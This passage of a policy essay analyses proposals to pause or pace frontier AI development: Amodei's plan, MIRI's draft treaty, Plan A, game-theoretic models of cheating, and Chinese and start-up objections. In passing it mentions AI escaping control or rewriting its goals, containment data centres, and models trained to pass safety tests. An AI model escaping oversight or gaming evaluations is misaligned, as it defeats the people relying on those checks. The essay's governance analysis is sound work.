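They also warn that developers could keep improving their methods during a pause and then make a sudden leap once it ended. A company worried about China could keep its lead this way while appearing to wait. mtslive similarly notes that companies can delay releasing new capabilities without slowing internal progress by nearly as much. But such a company would gain little safety, because both of the dangers that changed Amodei's mind, AI that builds its successors and swarms of agents that attack the wrong targets, can arise before a company releases anything. Reducing these dangers requires slowing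 internal work, which uses up the lead.

Bauschard doubts that "the lead" is a single thing that anyone could measure and use up. He points out that the US might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks the focus should be on specific advantages that one country could use against the other, such as cyberattacks that the other could not detect. This is a serious problem for a rule that lets companies slow down by exactly the amount of their lead, because the length of the slowdown would depend on the measure chosen. It is less of a problem for the general idea, since a slowdown much shorter than the lead on every important measure would still preserve the lead.

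### Whether widening the lead would speed up the race

A wide American lead, which Amodei calls breathing room, might frighten China into taking greater risks. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, on how Beijing might react if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The report warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

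This danger could also arise without his plan, because American companies could alarm Beijing by approaching general intelligence at full speed. A slowdown would postpone that moment, but chip limits would make the eventual advantage larger and harder to reverse, which is what the warning is about. The US already had export controls when Alaga and Schuett wrote in 2023, so some of the provocation has already happened. Any estimate of how much more would follow from tightening them is a guess.

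The New Indian Express bases a related objection on a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint models a race between two players, and the results depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the players' uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one outcome, which the preprint calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, Amodei expects this outcome and wants to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would be more harmful, and cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect.

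If the model is right, the objection is more serious for the global step than for the democratic one. American companies need China to stay behind if they are to slow down together, whatever its leaders believe. But an agreement with China requires those leaders to fear losing control of AI, and chip limits do nothing to persuade them. The newspaper notes that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. It adds that statements like Trump's make agreement harder because they present the winner's advantage as being as large as possible.

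Some critics accept Amodei's measures but object to how he presents them. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, though he admits that it did not cover political leaders. Mowshowitz also supports export controls. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote of Amodei's January essay that an aggressively adversarial framing does not lead to good outcomes. Beijing's response in September fits these warnings, although its officials might have objected to the chip limits even if Amodei had described them politely.

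Defenders of the plan can reply that a close race is worse, as Aschenbrenner argues and as Anthropic does in its policy paper. This argument is persuasive about the leaders, who have more room for caution when nobody is close behind, but it mostly leaves out the followers, who may take more risks the further behind they are.

### A plan from a front-runner

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race. It is preparing to go public, has had two consecutive profitable quarters and tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also questioned the motives behind the push for pacing.

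A company in Anthropic's position stands to gain from the plan. If every American company slowed down equally, the current ranking would tend to last longer. Limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's models from cheaper imitations, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. A related danger is that a leader could raise a false alarm. Alaga and Schuett suggested transparent evaluations and whistleblowing schemes to guard against this, because a company would probably need several teams to cooperate in the deception.

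Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always. He also argues that Anthropic's own racing makes others race. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, responds to similar suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He writes that every signatory he knows is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the danger were real.

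O'Callahan's evidence is about employees he knows, so it cannot establish what a chief executive wants. But Anthropic could be sincere and still propose a plan that serves its own interests. A better test is what the company would give up under the plan. Admitting evaluators would expose its internal work to outsiders, which is a real sacrifice but a small one compared with a year of slower progress. Anthropic has not promised to accept slower progress unless its competitors do too.

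## The case that only an agreement including China is worth making

Amodei's plan puts China last because an agreement with Beijing would be the hardest to reach. Others think that agreement matters most, since a slowdown without China can last only as long as the American lead does. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies and countries face the same problem, since each can slow its own work but not that of its rivals.

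A treaty would cover more developers than an agreement among companies, though it could not recall model weights that had already been published. Each government would promise to restrain every developer on its territory, including companies that had refused to join the company agreement and start-ups founded after the governments signed.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, have written a full draft of such a treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In a shorter conference version, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They argue that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would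 fail in the same way once the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft therefore limits the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. These limits apply without a model first having to fail a test.

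| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved methods |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computing power. People could keep using existing models. An international technical body could halt an approved run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. That would be an evaluation-triggered pause backed by governments, but it would apply only to models trained well below the frontier.

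Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that the treaty bans.

Verification depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. According to Scher and colleagues, a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the level at which a training run requires approval, but two years to reach the level at which runs are banned. A developer that stayed just under the cluster limit could therefore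 cheat only very slowly. Inspectors would monitor the declared clusters with cameras, power measurements and reruns of the operators' reported work. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The US and China would run the system through an executive council, where either could veto the technical body's decisions. This lets each country check the other directly, though it gives neither a reason to trust the other.

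### What happens to countries that do not sign

Scher and colleagues expect the US and China to bring in nearly all other countries, including reluctant ones. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, and would by default refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Even members would need the council's unanimous consent to buy chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

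Under the draft, a non-member could still rent chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors could check whether it was breaking the training limits, although Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this too. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. If a country outside the treaty pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then turn to "other means at their disposal", which could include force.

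The treaty would have major drawbacks even if everybody complied. Scher and colleagues concede that it would block useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse its monitoring powers. The US would also give up its technological lead, since American companies could no longer train models that Chinese companies were not allowed to train. The case for accepting these drawbacks is that the alternative is more dangerous, with many experts putting the chance of human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or who fears Chinese dominance more than uncontrolled AI, could accept every detail of the design and still reject the treaty.

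### Plan A: a pause with dates

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, sets out a less restrictive agreement called Plan A. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and the plan lets AI improve a great deal before it stops:

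- In 2029, the US and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence.
- In the early 2030s, companies in both countries train better models under a shared capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together.
- In 2035, both pause at roughly the level of the best human experts.
- In 2040, they restart.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text, explains how the United States and China could carry out an agreement without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would find existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres, then move them into licensed data centres, called "whitesites" in the scenario, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. Companies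 such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models and selling access to them from those sites.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a country would hide the rest and use them for a secret military project, and calculates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason for setting dates. Astral Codex Ten adds that arms agreements tend to collapse, citing New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in 2026, and the short-lived nuclear deal with Iran. A treaty would probably end before a fifty-year plan was complete.

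During the pause, AI systems as capable as top scientists would work inside data centres designed to prevent their escape, researching how to make more powerful systems safe. Development would resume only once that research succeeded. Astral Codex Ten would have humanity wait until 2100 if the research took that long, provided that AI systems already proven trustworthy were guarding against coups and war.

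Plan A also includes measures in case the deal breaks down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes kill switches that would let each side destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal. Alternatively, the US could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its new ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Neither military seems likely to welcome this, but without something like it, the side that broke the deal would keep everything it had built.

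Other countries matter less in Plan A than in MIRI's draft. They would have little say in the rules but would follow them in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produced. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" because no other country could do much with AI on its own. That would be more accurate if the US and China already controlled the chips than if they had only stopped training.

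### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

During a pause, AI models stop improving, but the stock of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects an agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which economists call diffusion. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as it closes. Suppose the leader stops. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month, the follower catches up after *T* months:

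T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In Gan's main case, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress and *T* is 12 months, twice the original lag.

If both countries pause, the gap *G* stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips, so its research is faster and *T* is shorter. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so *a* doubles every year. In his full model, where *a* also grows while the follower is catching up, a secret programme would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it began on the first day of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. The time it takes to catch up is also the time the other side has to notice and respond.

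Gan then asks how much inspection would deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught receives 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and both receive 1.0. A country therefore has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection is at least 32%, because the cheater's average payoff is then no better than 2.5. As *T* shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance that high, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

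| Months into the pause | Months to reach the frozen frontier | Detection rate needed (per month) | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | No |

At the assumed cost of inspection, neither country will pay for an inspection rate above about 5.6% a month. The agreement passes that limit in month 18.9, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

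The exact month means little, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. The direction of the effect and the factors that change it are more reliable. Halving the cost of inspection keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation stays worthwhile until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to begin at the assumed cost. American chip controls, to which China never agreed, may therefore make a treaty easier to keep even if they make it harder to negotiate.

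Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, well past all of these dates. But the secret programme in the model runs at the follower's full normal speed, whereas a cheat under Plan A would have only the chips it had hidden. Under MIRI's draft, a council could cap the number of AI chips made each year. This is a more direct remedy, because the time needed to catch up would no longer shrink if computing power stopped growing.

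The model also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. Gan points out that in his main case the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches AI better than the best human experts before the cheat does. The shrinking window is therefore dangerous mainly if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to disable the other side's defences.

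### How much Chinese participation adds

Gan's figures only partly support the view that no agreement without China is worth making. The probability of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, and to 27% if the follower pauses too. The follower's participation matters because it allows a longer pause. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, but a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7%.

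These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends once one of them gets through the risky period. If each country instead remains dangerous until it gets through the period itself, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the 12-month pause by the leader alone and 79% with the 24-month mutual pause. The starting probability is also an assumption. Still, the model suggests that a short pause without China could be worthwhile, but that a pause of several years could not be sustained without China.

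### How such an agreement would end

MIRI's draft and Plan A differ most on when the pause should end. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would continue the halt for decades if necessary, until the field of AI safety had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods worked. Plan A sets a date for ending the pause, though that date can be pushed back.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in earlier treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of those he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for how a state may leave early.

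A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limits to end then would spend the preceding months preparing to scale up. A council of experts could judge the real danger better, but governments might not accept its judgment. Finke recommends combining the two, with limits that hold for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

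The most likely extraordinary circumstance he can think of is an outsider catching up. He imagines a non-signatory obtaining enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, which would let a signatory leave in time to stay ahead. The right to leave may reassure governments enough to sign, but it also means that one determined non-signatory could end the pause for everyone, even if it never built a dangerous model.

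### Where the US and China stand

The two governments are far from either design. After Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported. Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

A channel for reporting incidents does not limit anyone's training. It resembles the first stage of MIRI's proposal. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then tighten the rules as political will grew. Chinese officials have rejected calls for a slowdown.

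### Whether verification would work

Rivals have inspected each other before. In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agreement would need more intrusive checks, because power use and network traffic give only clues about what a data centre is doing.

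They expect authorities to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. This is compatible with Plan A's estimate of 98.5%, since most chips are in large facilities, but a determined state could probably hide some. Whether that matters depends on how much a small number of chips can do, which better algorithms increase every year.

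The technology for monitoring chips is also immature. According to Astral Codex Ten, it could be ready in one to two years. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand covert cheating by a government, and knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until such mechanisms existed, inspectors would have to stay in the buildings or the chips would have to stay off. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would resist this. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but a government would be likely to hide a secret project at those sites.

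### Whether other countries would become havens

A company that disliked the rules might move to a country that had not signed, but it would struggle to train a frontier model there because so few companies control the chip supply. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China has the beginnings of a separate supply chain, which a treaty with China would put under inspection. Relocation is therefore a much stronger objection to a scheme that leaves China out, since Chinese chipmakers could then supply companies that moved.

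Better algorithms would weaken this control over time. If the computing power required keeps falling by a factor of three each year, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They propose restricting the algorithmic research itself. Astral Codex Ten warns that stopping such progress entirely could require authoritarian measures, and favors finishing the plan before algorithmic progress becomes a serious problem. Research restrictions are hard to enforce in countries that have not signed, and the second approach works only if safety research finishes on time.

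### Whether an agreement would come too late

Scher and colleagues believed that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but warned that delay could undermine it. They want to halt training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous merely to run, because checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking how people use an existing one. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models would not substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Amodei thought that AI was already helping to build its successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need closer monitoring of AI use than MIRI's draft provides.

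The agreement in Plan A's scenario begins in 2029, while Amodei fears a catastrophe within six to twelve months of September 2026. Governments could act sooner than in the scenario, but suspicious rivals are unlikely to have an arms-control treaty ready in a few months.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a reason not to wait for an agreement that includes China. They examined fifty older forms of control, from referees to financial supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They therefore ask laboratories only to publish who has the power to stop a system, which requires no slowdown or foreign consent. Laboratories could do this well before a treaty was ready, but it would not restrain a Chinese laboratory that ignored it.

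## Why outsiders object, and whether letting them catch up would answer them

Most of the calls to slow AI development in 2026 came from American companies that were already ahead, and most outsiders' objections start from that fact. Chinese officials complain that the rules would serve American power. Some Chinese engineers and at least one start-up founder complain that the rules would protect the leading companies. One possible answer is a catch-up allowance, which would let developers behind the frontier continue up to a set level while the leaders pause.

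### The Chinese government's objections

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Qi reports that he also called for open and inclusive AI development.

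China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, went further in an editorial the same day, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It called the American companies' move a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win a friendlier policy environment at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. It compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper also argued that restrictions were now moving to software because limits on chips and chipmaking equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models.

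A third complaint is that some countries use their lead in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, made this complaint in a journal belonging to China's internet regulator, The Insider reports.

The Chinese government does not deny that AI could become dangerous. Also on 14 September, China published an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the same regulator. It warns that AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the same process that helped to change Amodei's mind about slowing down, and that people should watch for AI developing faster than they can anticipate or control. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that there "could be serious consequences" if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI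 governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026).

Beijing therefore objects mainly to who writes the rules and what comes attached to them. Chinese officials describe what is attached to Amodei's plan fairly accurately, since the plan is meant to widen the American lead. Their complaint about exclusion is weaker, because his third step is to negotiate with China, though China would have no say in the standards that democratic countries agreed in his second step.

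China Daily also urges the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". But the reported passages of the framework call for vigilance and do not require any company to stop. China also has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

### What Chinese researchers say

Several Chinese engineers objected on social media in more personal terms. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported three of their posts:

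- Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can afford a pause, but people still building their careers cannot. He thought a general pause would close the frontier before rising companies could compete. He posted this the day before Amodei's essay appeared, when American companies were already discussing a slowdown.
- Lin Junyang, who used to lead research on the Qwen models, was exasperated that Americans wanted him to slow down just as he was trying to speed up.
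- Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and change its rules. The day before, he wrote, the goal had been to build artificial general intelligence.

All three wrote as individuals, and their objections apply to some proposals more than others. The first two steps of Amodei's plan would slow only companies in democratic countries, so Lin and He would not have to stop anything unless Beijing agreed. Chip limits would slow them without their consent, but that is a separate objection. Zhang's point applies to any freeze that a follower joins, because the follower would still be behind when the freeze ended.

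A freeze could also threaten some Chinese companies' survival. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai outside China) do not make a profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Ivan Su of the financial services firm Morningstar told the newspaper that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". He was talking about chip controls, but a freeze on training would also leave these companies without new models to show investors. Alibaba and Tencent could wait more easily because they have other businesses.

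On 13 September, the day before the government published its warning about self-improving AI, Zhipu announced that it had raised about $5 billion from investors. It plans to spend 60% of the money on its next GLM model and on a system that can train itself without help.

Senior Chinese academics, some of them government advisers, made a more specific case at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development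 strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reports.

These arguments are stronger against pacing than against evaluation-triggered pauses, which stop work only after a particular model fails a test. Such pauses are closer to Gao's idea of restricting particular systems, and a failed test is the kind of evidence Gong asks for. Chinese researchers might accept them more readily than a general slowdown, especially if Chinese institutions helped choose the tests.

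However, neither man has endorsed an evaluation-triggered pause, and Gao's examples concern systems that escape control, not models that help people make weapons. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, pointed out another difficulty, that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A rule like Gao's would therefore need tests during training, well before release.

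### What smaller companies say

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint from inside the Western industry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that a system designed for labs with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also thought the plan relied too heavily on the regulator, since Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but not about ensuring that the officials with the power to stop it were trustworthy.

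This is one founder's reaction, and his company would probably be exempt because Amodei's proposed law would bind only companies at or near the frontier. A company that makes video tools could even benefit if the law slowed larger rivals.

The objection is stronger for a start-up that wants to reach the frontier, as Thinking Machines might. It could work freely until it came close to the leaders, but would then have to pass mandatory tests and audits, admit outside evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The established companies would have had years to prepare for these rules and large revenues to pay for them.

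A freeze that covered start-ups would also make it harder for them to raise money. Alaga and Schuett expect investors to stay with leading developers that pause together, because less capable labs would offer lower returns. If so, newcomers would gain little investment from a pause, and the freeze would stop them from attracting more by training a better model.

### Three forms of catch-up allowance

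A catch-up allowance responds to Zhang's complaint by letting followers keep working during part of the pause. It could replace the freeze with a ceiling, exempt followers temporarily, or offer them something in return for joining.

Under a ceiling, every developer may train up to the same capability level but no further. The 2023 scheme resembles this. Participants halt work on models similar to the one that failed, so a participant with much weaker models could continue until its models became similar. But since Alaga and Schuett do not define similarity, that participant would not know in advance where it had to stop.

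OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds but has not said where to set them. It suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A trailing developer that focused on reasoning could therefore exceed a threshold without its perplexity score showing it. OpenAI has also not said who would enforce the limits.

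Amodei would let a regulator block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for those thresholds either. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, comes closest to a worked-out ceiling, because the US and China agree on one and raise it together. But it describes the 2030s, and a government could not adopt it as a rule today. MIRI's draft treaty sets exact limits on computing power, but they are too low for a company trying to catch up to train a model like today's best, so they work much like a freeze.

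A time-limited exemption would give followers a fixed number of months before they had to stop. Neither Alaga and Schuett nor OpenAI includes one, and neither Diario TI nor Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) mentions one in its summary of Amodei's principles. An exemption is simpler to administer than a ceiling because nobody has to measure capability, but a follower might advance further than expected before its time ran out.

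Proposals to give outsiders access in return for joining exist only in outline. MIRI's draft offers members supervised use of AI chips, and Plan A offers smaller countries a share of AI's benefits. For a pause triggered by an evaluation, the most relevant reward would be the safety methods that leading developers produced during the pause, since a follower whose model later failed the same test would need them.

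Leaders might be reluctant to share those methods, because some, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, also make the model more capable. Sharing the models themselves would be even harder to reconcile with Amodei's plan to penalise distillation. Leaders would give less away by sharing tests and incident reports. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong suggested that the US and China agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report.

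These forms address different objections. A ceiling or an exemption would help Zhang's rising companies and start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Sharing safety methods would partly address Chen's complaint about access to technology, though his main complaint is about chips. China Daily's complaint is about who makes the rules, so Beijing could reject even a generous allowance if American companies had designed it alone.

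### A follower four months behind

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leaders when they pause for six months. At full speed, the follower makes as much progress each month as the leaders usually do. At half speed, perhaps because it has fewer chips or can no longer copy the leaders' latest methods, it makes half as much. The table shows how far ahead the leaders would be when they resumed, measured in months of progress at their usual speed.

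| Rule during the pause | Leaders' lead, follower at full speed | Leaders' lead, follower at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, and the follower joins | 4 months | 4 months |
| Freeze, and the follower stays out | None; the follower is 2 months ahead | 1 month |
| Ceiling at the leaders' level, and the follower joins | 0 months | 1 month |
| Ceiling 2 months below the leaders' level, and the follower joins | 2 months | 2 months |

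A follower working at full speed would finish two months ahead if it stayed out and four months behind if it joined the freeze, so it would lose six months of relative position by joining. With a ceiling at the leaders' level, it would lose only two months. A follower working at half speed would never reach that ceiling, so it would lose nothing by accepting it.

In an evaluation-triggered pause, a ceiling at the leaders' level would let the follower build a model as capable as the one that failed the test and made the leaders stop. The ceiling would have to be lower, for example at the level of the last model that passed. If that model was two months older, a follower moving at full speed would have to give up four months of relative position to join. Losing four months is better than losing six, but that might not persuade a company that has to impress investors.

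A time-limited exemption would have less predictable results. If it lasted three months, the leaders would be one month ahead of a follower working at full speed when the pause ended, but two and a half months ahead of one working at half speed. Regulators would have to estimate the follower's speed before choosing the length of the exemption, and underestimating it could let the follower train a model as dangerous as the one that had failed.

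The allowance matters less if the follower is further behind. Chinese developers lag by about seven months on average, so one that stayed outside the agreement and kept working at full speed would still be about a month behind after a six-month pause. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, so they might also slow down when the leaders did. A second pause soon afterwards could erase the rest of the lead.

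A follower that accepted a ceiling would also have to run the tests and, in most versions of the scheme, admit an auditor or regulator. The leaders could then know whether its models were dangerous, which they could not if it stayed outside. To someone concerned mainly with safety, this could matter more than a lead of a month or two.

### Whether the leaders would agree

The leaders have shown little willingness to give up any of their lead. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A catch-up allowance would sacrifice some of both. It might still suit the leaders if a follower would otherwise stay out and overtake them. But if they expected chip controls to slow the follower to half speed, a ceiling at their own level would not give them a larger lead.

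American policymakers would also have to decide how much of a lead was enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be before it could comfortably slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she reports that nobody had a clear answer and infers from current policy that the answer is in effect "the larger, the better". If she is right, any rule designed to shrink the lead would meet resistance, even if the remaining lead was large enough for safety. The Chinese commentators whom Qi quotes make a cruder version of this point. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down and said that all of them wanted their rivals to.

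Events since September only partly support Ma. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back training, but according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Setting off a pause for advantage

The rules of a pause also affect who would want to start one. Alaga and Schuett say that both lagging and leading developers might trigger pauses dishonestly.

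A laggard could try to trigger a pause if each developer chooses its own auditor and a failed test by any auditor stops everyone. It would be hard to agree on a common danger threshold across different tests, so the laggard could look for an auditor whose test was easy to fail. It would gain little if the pause also froze its own work, because it would still be four months behind when work resumed. It could use the time to build data centres, which the scheme does not restrict, but it would also lose income.

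A catch-up allowance gives the laggard a much stronger reason to cheat. In the example, a follower that joins and develops at full speed gains four months on the leaders during a six-month pause with a ceiling at their level. Placing the ceiling below the model that failed would remove part of this incentive. A laggard that made its own model fail would then have to stop too, so it could gain only if a leader's model failed.

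A laggard might therefore look for faults in the leaders' models or press for stricter tests. This could be useful if the faults were real, since a rival has good reason to search hard, but a test might also exaggerate them. Using the same auditor for all developers would prevent them from choosing one that favored them. A second auditor could repeat the test before the pause began, though this would delay the response to a real danger.

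Leaders have a different motive, because a freeze preserves their position. They would be most tempted to raise a false alarm just before a rival released a better model, although they would also have to stop training and restrict customers' access to similar models. A ceiling weakens the temptation when the rival is far behind, because that rival could keep working, but not when the rival is almost level with the leader. For example, OpenAI could still use a false alarm against Anthropic even if the rules let DeepSeek continue.

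Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblowing schemes as safeguards against manipulation, but these would be less convincing in Beijing if the tests, the auditors and the whistleblowers were all American. China Daily in effect accuses the leading developers of such manipulation when it calls their slowdown a coordinated play.

Developers may want to hide a failed test more often than to fake one, because a pause is so expensive. Alaga and Schuett also expect some developers to train their models to pass the tests. No one has yet run a scheme like theirs, so there is no record of which kind of cheating is more common. A company with little revenue and a small chance of winning the race has the least to lose from a false alarm, which is a reason to take particular care in designing allowances for laggards.

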